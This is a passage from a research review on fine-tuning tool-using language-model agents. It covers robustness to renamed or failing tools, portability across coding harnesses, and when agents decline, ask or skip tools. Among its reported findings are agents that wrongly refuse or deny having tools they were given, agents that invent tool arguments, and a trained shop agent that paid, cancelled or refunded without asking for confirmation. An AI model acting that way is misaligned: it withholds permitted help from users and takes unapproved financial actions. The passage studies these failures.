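RL didn't help with everything. When the researchers surrounded the request with irrelevant chat, the RL agent's accuracy fell to 61 per cent, while the SFT agent's fell only to 75 per cent.

### Adding disturbed runs to the training data

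The proposed remedy, perturbation-augmented fine-tuning, leaves the SFT method alone and changes the data:

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{PAFT}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}} \,\cup\, \alpha\,\mathcal{G}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}})$$

$\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}}$ is the original collection of successful runs, $\mathcal{G}$ is a procedure that disturbs a run, and $\alpha$ is the share of disturbed runs, normally 30 per cent. There are three kinds of disturbance:

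- **Altered replies.** The procedure inserts an unexpected reply, such as a notice that a tool has moved, followed by the action that deals with it.
- **Fatal errors.** It replaces a reply with an error that nothing can fix, and ends the run with a refusal.
- **Reworded tools.** A language model rewrites tool names and descriptions while keeping their meaning.

The next table shows how much each agent's accuracy changed from its baseline and how often it refused after a fatal error. All the trained agents had 800 steps.

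| Training | Familiar-name test | Reply test | New-domain test | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −29.8% | −8.5% | −8.5% | 12.2% |
| Ordinary SFT | −50.4% | −45.3% | −28.0% | 0.2% |
| SFT with all three disturbances | −4.1% | −5.3% | −9.8% | 99.6% |
| Altered replies only | −30.1% | −3.2% | −27.0% | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors only | −38.9% | −36.5% | −31.7% | 99.2% |
| Reworded tools only | −14.9% | −34.2% | −10.6% | 2.1% |

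It is uncertain what the second and third columns measure. Lv and colleagues describe the second as redirection, but it doesn't match their detailed redirection results. They describe the third as the test of reversed dependencies, but its figures for the first two rows are those of the new-domain test in their detailed results. Reversed dependencies actually lowered the untrained model's score by 31 per cent and the SFT agent's by 52 per cent, but the remedy's effect on them is unknown.

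Each kind of disturbance mainly fixed the failure it was designed to fix. This is better evidence for the proposed mechanisms than the original tests, because adding a disturbance changes the suspected cause and leaves the rest of the training the same. Learning to work around odd replies taught the agent almost nothing about when to give up. The share of disturbed runs mattered less than their variety. The refusal rate was 90.4 per cent when 20 per cent of runs were disturbed and 96.4 per cent when 40 per cent were.

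For *PALADIN* (2025), researchers built a larger set of similar data, with more than 50,000 runs, by cutting recorded runs off at a tool failure and having GPT-5 write the recovery. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports that runs with recoveries taught a 35-billion-parameter model to be aware of errors far better than successful runs from the same workflows did. Like DAgger's corrections, such data can go out of date as the agent improves, as *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) points out. That matters less for outages and renamed tools, which don't depend on the agent, than for the agent's own mistakes.

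### What near-total refusal might cost

An agent that refuses 99.6 per cent of impossible tasks might also refuse some possible ones. Suppose 10 of the shop's 1,000 daily requests run into a fatal error. The remedy would prevent about 10 invented answers, but if the agent wrongly refused 2 per cent of the other 990 requests, it would turn away about 20 customers it could have helped.

Lv and colleagues don't report how often the agent refuses solvable tasks, or its accuracy with unchanged tools after the new training. The reply test gives some indirect evidence that such refusals weren't frequent, because its tasks were solvable and the agent trained on all three disturbances lost only 5.3 per cent of its score. Even the agent trained only on fatal errors lost less than the ordinary SFT agent, so it can't have been giving up at every unexpected reply.

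A better test would return a bare error while leaving available a spare tool that the error doesn't mention. An agent that had learned to look for alternatives would find the tool, while one that had learned to refuse after any bare error would stop. The researchers ran this test on ordinary SFT and RL agents but report no result for the remedy.

In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), a different team from FireAct's, took a more cautious approach to impossible tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B with RL on customer-service tasks in which the agent had to retry a tool, switch to another, or recognize that no route remained. They didn't reward the agent for correctly stopping, because that might have taught it to stop too soon. With working tools, the final system solved 63.9 per cent of held-out retail tasks, compared with 64.3 per cent before training, so practice on impossible tasks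 did no measurable harm. But without that reward the researchers can't show that the agent learned when to stop, so it remains unclear whether an agent can refuse reliably without solving fewer of the tasks that are possible.

### A real map service and larger models

To check whether the sandbox had caused their findings, Lv and colleagues replaced its distance tool with the live driving-distance service of Amap, a Chinese map company, and retrained both agents. The same patterns appeared, including the SFT agent's near-zero refusal rate. Only one of the twelve tools was real, and the model was the same size.

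*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with up to 32 billion parameters on 199 short requests. In one group of tests, the harness returned an error, such as a timeout, for the model's first tool call and checked whether the next call was correct. In another, two tools did nearly the same job and had misleading names. For example, a user might ask for the cheapest option when the tool with "Budget" in its name was the more expensive one. The models included three versions of Qwen2.5-3B that can be compared directly.

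| Qwen2.5-3B | No change | After one tool error | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.8% | 37.1% | 16.2% |
| After SFT | 59.8% | 2.1% | 15.5% |
| After RL | 63.8% | 32.3% | 18.8% |

After an error, the SFT agent almost never made the right call and did much worse than the untrained model in absolute terms. The scoring is harsh because an agent must call the correct tool again even after a message that its credentials are invalid, when stopping might be sensible. But the same rule applied to all three models, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

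Misleading names hurt the SFT agent no more than they hurt the untrained model. This seems to conflict with Lv and colleagues' account of symbolic anchoring, but the test requests came from separate benchmarks, so the agent may not have had familiar names to rely on. The result also shows that models can choose tools by name without fine-tuning.

Using larger models didn't solve either problem. Among untrained Qwen3 models, a tool error lowered the 8B version's score by 29 points and the 32B version's by 38. Chen and colleagues found losses in still larger prompted models. They made 40 per cent of tool calls liable to fail or return bad data, with at most five faults per task, and Qwen3-235B's score on retail tasks fell from 57.9 to 42.1 per cent. Scores fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of seven models and ten sets of tasks.

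In the same study, ordinary SFT made almost no difference to how well Qwen3-4B coped with tool failures. The model solved 24.0 per cent of retail tasks when tools failed, compared with 23.2 per cent before training. Its score with working tools didn't change either, so the training may have had little effect overall.

A prompt helped much more than RL. Chen and colleagues gave the untrained 4B model a prompt containing a list of fallback tools, rules for retrying, and estimates of how often each kind of failure could be overcome. Its success rate under failures rose from 20.1 to 36.9 per cent on held-out tasks. RL alone raised it to 26.4 per cent, and RL with the prompt raised it to 40.8 per cent. The system updated its estimates after every task using the benchmark's result, but a working shop wouldn't always have such a result. In a separate comparison with fixed estimates, the prompt still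 raised success from 23.2 to 37.8 per cent.

### Unfamiliar environments

Changing the whole environment is a harder test than changing one tool. *AgentRefine* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3 agents on ALFWorld, the simulated household, and on environments that the fine-tuned agents hadn't been trained on. One agent, Agent-FLAN, had been trained on ALFWorld runs.

| Tasks solved | ALFWorld | BabyAI (grid world) | SciWorld (science tasks) | PDDL (planning puzzles) |
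|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompted | 22.4% | 45.5% | 7.8% | 10.0% |
| Agent-FLAN, 8B | 67.2% | 25.0% | 1.1% | 8.3% |
| AgentRefine, 8B | 44.8% | 37.5% | 14.4% | 16.6% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, prompted | 67.2% | 48.2% | 42.2% | 55.0% |
| Agent-FLAN, 70B | 80.5% | 32.1% | 5.5% | 25.0% |
| AgentRefine, 70B | 67.2% | 44.6% | 17.7% | 38.3% |

Agent-FLAN did better than the prompted models on the household tasks and worse on all the others, and its losses were larger at 70 billion parameters. In SciWorld, the 8B agent looked for drawers and countertops that exist only in ALFWorld. Rewording the available actions hurt it even on the household tasks, where its success rate ranged from 1.5 to 52.2 per cent across five rewordings. The comparison with the prompted models doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned agents started from Llama's base version, without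 the general instruction training that the prompted models had received.

Fu and colleagues trained their own agent on invented environments. GPT-4o wrote the settings and tasks, then simulated both the environment and the agent, and each run had to include at least two mistakes followed by corrections. The mistakes stayed in the context, but the researchers excluded their tokens from the training loss so that the model learned to correct mistakes without learning to make them. In a test with 8,000 examples, training on the mistakes as well lowered success on ALFWorld from 48.5 to 29.9 per cent. Training on runs with no mistakes left ALFWorld about the same (49.3 per cent) but lowered success on BabyAI from 37.1 to 30.4 per cent and on the planning puzzles from 21.7 to 11.7 per cent.

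This agent beat the prompted model on two of the three unfamiliar environments in the table at 8 billion weights, but did worse on all three at 70 billion. Practice with mistakes made fine-tuning less harmful in new environments, but prompting a strong general model was still the better choice there.

### Does SFT memorize while RL generalizes?

According to *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Chu and colleagues found in "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" (2025) that SFT did well on familiar tasks but often failed when the instructions or observations changed, while RL applied after SFT held up better. *Debunk the Myth* attributes these failures to training on a single, fixed prompt, from which a model can learn to connect particular words with particular actions.

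RL agents handle some tool changes and errors better than SFT agents, but not all. They kept more of their accuracy in Lv and colleagues' tests of names and redirection, and in Zhou and colleagues' test of tool errors. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) also reports better error recovery when RL follows SFT, although recovery was still the agent's weakest ability. But when dependencies were reversed, the RL agent lost as large a share of its score as the SFT agent, and one tool error lowered the score of Zhou and colleagues' RL agent more than that of the untrained model.

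RL can also hurt an agent's performance outside its training environment. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found average gains of only about 3 points in unseen environments for 3B and 7B agents. After training on BabyAI, the 7B agent's score on WebShop, the simulated shop, fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

The content of the training runs seems to matter at least as much as the training method. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, for a very simple model, that SFT carries over to new prompts when the methods those prompts require were common enough in training, while RL carries over more widely. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that training content matters for RL too. They retrained their RL agent on requests with typos, duplicate tools and misleading names, but no tool errors. The drop in score from a tool error shrank from 31.5 to 23.1 points, about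 the same as the untrained model's drop, mainly because the agent was less likely to give up without making a second call.

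## Does a fine-tuned agent still work in a different harness?

Moving an agent to a different harness changes its instructions, tools and call format, as well as how the harness displays results and shortens the history. Builders who download a fine-tuned coding model often face this change, because most public collections of training runs come from one harness, OpenHands, while companies choose a harness for its cost, licence, speed or privacy.

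Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, built a program that translates messages between a harness and a model, so they could swap models without modifying the harness. They compared four fine-tuned coding models with the two general models those were fine-tuned from, on the 500 repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. OpenHands and OpenCode are open-source harnesses, Claude Code is Anthropic's harness, and mini-swe-agent is a program of about 100 lines that only lets the model run shell commands.

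| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent | Best minus worst | Worst as share of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (original) | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% | 21.0 points | 28% |
| SWE-Lego, from Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% | 44.2 points | 16% |
| SERA, from Qwen3-32B | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% | 27.8 points | 49% |
| Nex-N1, from Qwen3-32B | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% | 35.2 points | 31% |
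| Qwen3-30B-A3B (original) | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% | 13.6 points | 51% |
| Nebius, from Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% | 29.3 points | 41% |

SWE-Lego and the Nebius model were fine-tuned on OpenHands runs, and Nex-N1 on runs in several formats. The OpenHands scores of all four fine-tuned models come from earlier reports, so gaps of a few points between the OpenHands column and the others may reflect different test conditions.

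Most of the losses were partial. The Nebius model, for example, lost 4 points in Claude Code, 14 in OpenCode and 29 in mini-swe-agent. SWE-Lego collapsed in OpenCode because it wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode couldn't parse, so most of its runs contained no usable action.

SERA and Nex-N1 at first failed completely in Claude Code. Their builders had trained them on sequences of at most 32,768 tokens, and Claude Code allows up to 32,000 tokens for a reply. If a request reserves that much for the reply, only 768 tokens are left for the input. The researchers fixed this by extending the models' context length, and the table shows the scores after the fix.

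### Does fine-tuning cause the gap?

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes a model more dependent on its harness, because the gap in points between the highest and lowest scores across harnesses is wider for each fine-tuned model than for either original model. But this gap can widen just because a model improves. If training doubled a model's score in every harness, the gap would double too, even though the model depended on its harness no more than before.

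The evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuned models lose a larger share of their score than the original models when the harness changes. In its worst harness, Qwen3-32B keeps 28 per cent of its best score. SERA and Nex-N1 keep more than that, and SWE-Lego keeps less. The Nebius model keeps 41 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for its original. SWE-Lego's poor result comes from an unreadable format in OpenCode, and without that harness it keeps 71 per cent of its best score.

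Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Orchard*. They had one teacher model, MiniMax-M2.5, repair software in two harnesses, OpenHands and mini-swe-agent, and collected about 12,000 successful runs in each. They then fine-tuned one copy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each set. The copy trained on mini-swe-agent runs solved 57.9 per cent of SWE-bench Verified in mini-swe-agent but only 19.0 per cent in OpenHands. The copy trained on OpenHands runs solved 53.5 per cent in OpenHands and 28.0 per cent in mini-swe-agent.

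Each copy did far better in the harness it was trained in. If the gap came from one harness being harder, both copies should have done worse in that harness, so training must account for most of the difference. The copy trained in mini-swe-agent even scored slightly lower in OpenHands than the original model, which solved 22.0 per cent.

Fine-tuning can still be worthwhile for a builder who plans to use a different harness. In Thangarajah and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuned models beat their originals in 15 of 16 comparisons, with SWE-Lego in OpenCode the only exception. But a score from one harness doesn't reliably predict which model will do best in another. SERA led in OpenHands, Nex-N1 in Claude Code and SWE-Lego in mini-swe-agent, while SERA and the Nebius model tied in OpenCode. A trial of a few dozen tasks in the intended harness would reveal an unreadable call format, but ranking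 models that score within a few points of each other would take hundreds.

Prompted models also depend on their harness. Before fine-tuning for this work, Qwen3-32B solved 29.0 per cent of tasks in OpenHands and 8.0 per cent in mini-swe-agent. The strongest models may be less sensitive to the harness, since Thangarajah and colleagues cite a score above 74 per cent for a leading model in mini-swe-agent. But neither they nor Peng and colleagues ran leading models in several harnesses.

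### Is planning the missing skill?

Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuned model performs poorly in a new harness mainly because it hasn't learned the harness's planning conventions. They distinguish explicit from implicit planning. Explicit planning means writing a plan before changing anything, as in the planning modes of Claude Code and OpenCode. Implicit planning is how a harness leads the model to organize its work, including how small the steps are, when to stop reading code and start editing, and what to do after a failure.

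All four harnesses use the same basic loop of action and observation, but they also differ in their tools, call formats and handling of long histories. The shared loop therefore doesn't establish the researchers' claim that a model trained in one harness should be able to work in the others once it knows their conventions. They acknowledge that they haven't separated planning from these other differences.

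In their simplest test, they had the Nebius model and Nex-N1 write a plan first, in both Claude Code and OpenCode. Each score rose by about two points, so the gap between the two harnesses stayed at about 10 points for the Nebius model and 25 for Nex-N1. This suggests that a missing plan explains little of the gap.

A larger experiment varied which model wrote the plan. In Claude Code, Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 42.8 per cent of tasks with no plan, 48.2 per cent with its own plan and 49.2 per cent with a plan from a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model. It solved 54.2 or 56.0 per cent with plans from Claude Opus 4.5, depending on a setting, and 57.8 per cent with plans from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

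The researchers attribute the 15-point gain to better planning and compare it with the losses between harnesses. But the planner could spend up to 500 turns reading the code before it wrote anything, so a plan from Sonnet may have contained the bug's location and most of the repair. That information would help in any harness and has little to do with conventions. The gain is also smaller than seven of the losses in the table above, measured from each model's OpenHands score.

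They also tried to train the model to plan. They collected 576 successful runs of GLM-4.7, an open model, in Claude Code, in which it wrote a plan and then carried it out. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-Coder-30B on the planning phase alone and another on both phases. Without a plan, the planning-only copy solved 53.8 per cent of tasks and the copy trained on both phases solved 52.8, about 10 points more than before training. When each copy wrote its own plan first, the planning-only copy solved 53.2 per cent and the other 55.8.

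Thangarajah and colleagues infer that the planning phase teaches the implicit conventions and that a model must also see plans carried out before it learns to use them. They may be right, but the second copy's 3-point benefit from planning amounts to 15 tasks, which could be partly chance. The planning phase also contains far more than plans. It supplied about 25 training examples per run, most of which presumably show the model searching and reading code with Claude Code's tools. Familiarity with those tools could explain the improvement just as well. Training a third copy on the execution phase alone would help separate the explanations, but the researchers leave this to future work.

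They then moved the copy trained on both phases to harnesses it hadn't seen.

| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, no plan | 42.8% | 46.0% | 35.4% |
| Before training, own plan | 48.2% | 47.4% | 37.2% |
| After training in Claude Code, no plan | 52.8% | 47.6% | 39.2% |
| After training in Claude Code, own plan | 55.8% | 49.4% | 42.4% |

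The researchers report gains of 3.4 points in OpenCode and 7.0 in mini-swe-agent, but they gave the trained model a plan and the original model none. When neither has a plan, training adds 10.0 points in Claude Code, 1.6 in OpenCode and 3.8 in mini-swe-agent. Training therefore didn't lower scores in the other harnesses, as the losses in Peng and colleagues' test might suggest it would. But most of the benefit was in Claude Code, the training harness, and the gap between the best and worst harness, which training on plans was meant to close, grew from 10.6 to 13.6 points.

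The trained model did no worse in a newer release of Claude Code with changed tool schemas. It solved 54.6 per cent of tasks without a plan and 57.2 per cent with one. The original model has no score on the newer release, so the small rise over the older version may come from the harness.

### Training in several harnesses

Another remedy is to train on runs from more than one harness. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen3 model on 107,185 runs, of which 12,213 came from OpenHands and the rest from mini-swe-agent. The model solved 64.3 per cent of SWE-bench Verified in mini-swe-agent and 62.1 per cent in OpenHands, a gap of 2.2 points, compared with 39 points after training in mini-swe-agent alone.

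OpenHands supplied only 11 per cent of the runs, about as many as in the earlier test. The mixed model still scored 62.1 per cent in OpenHands, compared with 53.5 per cent for the copy trained only on OpenHands runs. The extra runs from mini-swe-agent seem to have taught it skills it could also use in OpenHands, once it had enough examples of how OpenHands works. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the larger collection also had more tasks and a second teacher, but it suggests that builders may not need equal amounts of data from every harness.

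Training in two harnesses helped less when the model ran in a third. In Kimi-CLI, which none of the training runs had used, its score fell to 45.0 per cent. OpenSWE-32B, another open coding model, solved 54.9 per cent of tasks in mini-swe-agent but only 3.6 per cent in Kimi-CLI. A third model, Scale-SWE, produced malformed calls in both harnesses. Peng and colleagues credit their model's advantage partly to training in two harnesses. But the three models also differ in their data and teachers, and OpenSWE-32B started from a different base model, so it is unknown how much the second harness contributed.

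Peng and colleagues conclude that an agent must be trained in several harnesses to work well across many. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that this isn't sufficient, pointing to Nex-N1, which was trained on several formats but still lost about half its score in OpenCode and more in mini-swe-agent. The fall in Kimi-CLI also suggests that training on a mix of harnesses mainly helps in those harnesses. The two papers disagree more clearly about training in a single harness. Thangarajah and colleagues think it can produce a portable skill if the runs contain good planning, but gains of 2 to 5 points in unfamiliar harnesses are weak evidence for that.

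Training in several harnesses might also help an agent use a better one. Peng and colleagues trained an office assistant, with SFT and then RL, in both a plain loop and ZeroClaw, a harness that can also start helper agents and compact the history. The trained assistant succeeded in all three attempts on 31.7 per cent of tasks in the plain loop and 41.0 per cent in ZeroClaw. The original model did so on 14.3 per cent in the plain loop and 20.5 per cent in ZeroClaw. The trained assistant therefore gained more percentage points from ZeroClaw than the original model, but its relative gain was smaller. There is also no version trained in only one harness to compare it with.

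### Adding a better harness after training

The coding harnesses differ in many ways. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) made three versions of one harness for ALFWorld, the simulated household. The versions differ only in how much help they give the agent. The low version describes each of 13 tools in one line. The middle version also lists, at every step, the tools the agent can use then. The high version adds fuller descriptions, including what the agent must do before using a tool, and a reminder of what the agent is carrying.

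All the training in this study is RL, so its results may not hold for SFT. The researchers used GRPO, which compares several attempts at a task and gives every step in an attempt the same credit, and GiGPO, which also compares individual steps taken from the same situation.

| Tasks solved | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, prompted | 28.1% | 31.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before RL | 7.4% | 16.1% | 29.0% |
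| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO in the same harness | 55.6% | 76.2% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO in the low harness, then moved | n/a | 55.5% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GiGPO in the same harness | 81.0% | 83.0% | 86.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GiGPO in the low harness, then moved | n/a | 79.6% | 82.2% |

Prompted agents benefited greatly from the help, with GPT-5 Mini more than doubling its score. But the 7B model trained with GRPO in the low harness gained nothing when it got the same help after training, and it scored more than 20 points below copies that had the help throughout training. This gap was much smaller when the 7B model was trained with GiGPO. But a 3B model trained with GiGPO scored 82.1 per cent when it was trained in the high harness, compared with 67.6 per cent when it got the help only after training.

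Results on tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp suggest why. The 7B model solved 18 per cent of these in the low harness before GRPO training and none afterwards. It still solved none when the high harness was added after training, while a copy trained in the high harness solved 86 per cent. RL can only reinforce actions that sometimes lead to success. In the low harness, the agent probably succeeded too rarely to learn these tasks, and settled on habits that made no use of the information the high harness later provided.

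Further training in the new harness recovers some of the lost performance. Kim and colleagues took the 3B model trained with GiGPO in the low harness and trained it in the high harness for another 20 per cent of the original budget. Its score rose from 67.6 to 75.9 per cent, still 6 points below the copy trained in the high harness from the start.

The harness used in training also affected how well agents handled new tool schemas. One schema renamed the tools and their parameters, so `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` became `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")`. The other also merged the 13 tools into 5, so the same call became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. Each agent kept the level of help it had in training.

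| Qwen2.5-7B | Original tools | Renamed | Renamed and merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL, low | 7.4% | 7.9% | 13.5% |
| Before RL, high | 29.0% | 26.3% | 35.8% |
| GRPO, low | 55.6% | 54.3% | 2.7% |
| GRPO, middle | 76.2% | 78.2% | 63.6% |
| GRPO, high | 77.9% | 74.8% | 53.0% |
| GiGPO, low | 81.0% | 74.9% | 33.2% |
| GiGPO, middle | 83.0% | 83.0% | 37.8% |
| GiGPO, high | 86.9% | 82.5% | 69.6% |

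Renaming the tools did little damage, as in Lv and colleagues' sandbox, but merging them did a lot. The agent trained with GRPO in the low harness did worse with the merged tools than the original model did. The agents trained with GiGPO in the low and middle harnesses sent malformed calls 81 and 75 per cent of the time, respectively, often with invented names such as `GoTo("countertop 1")`. For the high harness, only about 4 per cent of calls were malformed, though many of the rest were for actions that were impossible at that moment.

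The middle harness named the usable tools at every step, but the agent trained there with GiGPO still made up other names. The fuller descriptions may have worked better because they contained information that was useful during training, so the agent had a reason to read them. In this study, they always appeared with the reminder of what the agent was carrying, so the effect of the descriptions alone is unknown.

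Some of this help would be hard to provide elsewhere. The list of usable tools comes from the simulator, which tracks the full state of the household. The online shop could write fuller tool descriptions before training, but its harness couldn't always determine which actions are possible next.

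## Does fine-tuning change when an agent declines, asks or leaves a tool alone?

Sometimes an agent should ask a question, refuse or answer directly instead of calling a tool. If Ms Duarte bought two kettles last week, the agent should ask the clerk which one broke. If the clerk wants a refund for a friend who never bought anything, the agent should refuse. If the clerk only wants the confirmation email translated into Portuguese, the agent can do that without a tool.

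Runs selected for success seldom show an agent declining, asking or leaving a tool alone. A script that checks for a €40 refund in the shop's records will reject a run that ends in a question or a refusal, and dataset builders mostly choose tasks that the tools can solve. SFT on such runs makes the model more likely to call a tool in nearly every context. Lv and colleagues' SFT agent was trained on runs of this kind, and it almost never reported that a fatal tool error had made a task impossible.

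### Tools that only look relevant

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with LoRA on about 21,000 examples. About 6,000 came from EffectWorld, a simulated office they built, and the rest came from public collections of tool-use runs. They tested the model on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which includes "irrelevance" prompts where no offered tool fits and the model should not call any.

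| BFCL accuracy, Qwen3-4B | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance prompts by the benchmark's authors | 88.8% | 75.0% |
| Irrelevance prompts from users | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| Multi-turn conversations, basic version | 26.0% | 35.5% |
| Multi-turn conversations with a required parameter missing | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| All multi-turn conversations | 21.9% | 26.6% |

On single-turn prompts, SFT fixed 157 answers and broke 272. Half of the broken answers were to irrelevance prompts, where the trained model called a tool instead of declining. It usually chose the tool closest in topic and made up any arguments missing from the request. For example, it called a tool that computes the internal rate of return when asked for an external rate, and a mortgage calculator when asked about compound interest.

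The training data can explain both the losses and the gains. All 14,999 public runs contained a tool call, and the EffectWorld tasks that needed no call were plainly unrelated to the tools. In training, a request that matched a tool's topic therefore always led to a call. But the EffectWorld tasks also gave the model practice in two skills that help in the multi-turn conversations: carrying information from one turn to the next and asking for missing details, which a scripted user then supplied.

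The model's higher score when parameters were missing suggests that it asked more often, though the score measures correct outcomes, not questions. But when two contacts in the simulated office shared a first name, the model never asked which one the user meant, before or after training. A version trained on an earlier mix of data invited the wrong person to 22 of 45 meetings.

The effect of fine-tuning on irrelevance prompts, where no available tool fits the request, depended on the model. Qwen3-1.7B, trained the same way, fell from 81.2 to 35.4 per cent in how often it correctly called no tool on the paper's own prompts. Falcon3-3B's score was already low before fine-tuning and stayed at about 34 per cent.

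### Adding examples of declining

Adding refusals to the training data can make a model decline to use tools it has. Kovalenko and Redchych's first training mix included about 780 public runs with stock phrases about lacking access to a suitable tool. After training on it, the model answered 374 of 400 simple Python prompts without making a call, and in 255 of those answers it denied having the tool it had been given. Its score on BFCL prompts that require a call fell from 88.0 to 31.4 per cent, while its success on familiar office tasks rose from 52.6 to 99.4 per cent. A builder who tested only on the office tasks would have missed the problem. Filtering out the stock refusals restored the calls but also removed examples that had taught the model to decline.

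They then tried two kinds of replacement. In the first, they removed the necessary tool from a tenth of the office tasks, so that the right response was to say what was missing. Accuracy stayed at 75.0 per cent on the authors' irrelevance prompts and fell to 66.4 per cent on the users' prompts. In the second, they added 1,500 requests paired with tools on the same topic that couldn't do the job. Accuracy on the authors' prompts rose to 89.6 per cent, level with the untrained model.

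This supports their explanation that the model needs training examples with tools that look relevant but aren't. However, the target answers in these examples came from the model before fine-tuning, and the researchers kept only requests it had declined. Training on its own answers may also have helped to preserve its original behaviour, however relevant the tools looked.

Training on near misses had a serious drawback. In a simulated shop with unfamiliar tools, the untrained model paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 7 times in 547 tasks. The first filtered version did so 24 times, and the version trained on near misses 64 times. The near-miss version's success on refunds of delivered orders fell from 86 to 5 per cent because it no longer asked before acting. For an agent that handles money, acting without confirmation is probably worse than calling a mortgage calculator by mistake.

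Preference training may teach this choice better than ordinary fine-tuning does. In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) tested whether models could choose between calling a tool, asking a follow-up question and saying that the tools can't answer the question. Preference training improved this choice considerably more than ordinary fine-tuning did. Kovalenko and Redchych's preference training made their model worse at declining. However, their training pairs taught it to prefer calls over stock refusals, and none taught it to prefer a proper decline over a call.

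### When the model can answer without a tool

An agent may also call a suitable tool that it doesn't need, such as a calculator for 20 + 20. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, studied this choice with a benchmark of arithmetic, factual and step-tracing tasks at three levels of difficulty. They first ran each model without tools, then labelled the tool unnecessary for that model on the tasks it solved and necessary on the rest.

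They used these labels to build SFT data from 900 tasks. The model trained on its own direct answer when a task didn't need the tool, and on a full run with tool calls when it did. Unlike most collections of successful runs, this one included many decisions not to call the tool. The table shows results on 2,250 other tasks.

| Model | No training | SFT | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2%, 2,709 calls | 91.0%, 2,211 calls | 88.3%, 2,128 calls |
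| Qwen3-4B | 89.2%, 2,118 calls | 91.3%, 2,140 calls | 88.5%, 1,309 calls |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5%, 3,708 calls | 81.7%, 3,777 calls | 69.7%, 2,381 calls |

SFT made all three models more accurate but substantially reduced tool calls only for the smallest. After training on 6,000 examples, Qwen3-4B made slightly more calls than before training and was less accurate than after training on 900. A missing type of example therefore can't be the only reason that SFT fails to teach models to avoid unnecessary calls. But these totals don't show which tasks the calls were for, so SFT may have moved some calls from easy tasks to hard ones.

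The probe in the last column is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations just before it starts to answer. It computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at the last input token, $w$ and $b$ are learned from the same 900 tasks, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the model needs a tool. If $p$ is below a chosen threshold, the harness starts the model's reply with a sentence saying that it can solve the task directly. Otherwise the sentence says that it needs a tool. The model then continues from there.

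Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 89 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The activations therefore contain information about when a tool is needed, but the models often don't act on it. The researchers acknowledge that part of this information may just be how difficult a task looks.

The probe's main advantage is that a builder can choose how many calls to cut. At a threshold of 0.5, it cut Qwen3-4B's calls by 38 per cent and lowered accuracy by less than one point. At 0.1, its accuracy was close to the SFT model's, but it made slightly more calls. It did badly with Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy fell by about 10 points.

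Prompts gave much cruder control than the probe. Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" changed little. Telling them that tools were expensive reduced calls by 0.46 per task on average across six models but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, whereas the probe reduced calls by 0.48 and lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points. Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.5 to 31.2 per cent, because it described tool calls without making them.

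### Restraint in prompted models

Prompted models differ greatly in restraint even without further training. Soni, in *ToolFailBench* (2026), compared 19 models on 1,000 single-turn tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needed a tool whose reply contradicted a plausible guess, so a model that relied on memory would get the answer wrong. The other 250 were controls, which offered the same tools but needed none. The benchmark separates four failures:

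- skipping a necessary call
- calling the tool but ignoring its result
- adding made-up information to the answer
- calling a tool when none is needed.

The best model used tools cleanly 86.33 per cent of the time. Most models rarely made unnecessary calls, but Llama-3.1-70B called a tool on 78 per cent of the controls. It handled only 8.91 per cent of them correctly, while Qwen2.5-72B, a model of nearly the same size, handled 98.00 per cent correctly. The 8B version of Llama-3.1 also often made unnecessary calls, so Soni's results suggest that training rather than size explains the problem. A model may therefore have such tendencies before it is fine-tuned, and a test of the finished agent alone would not show which ones the fine-tuning had added.

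### Harmful requests

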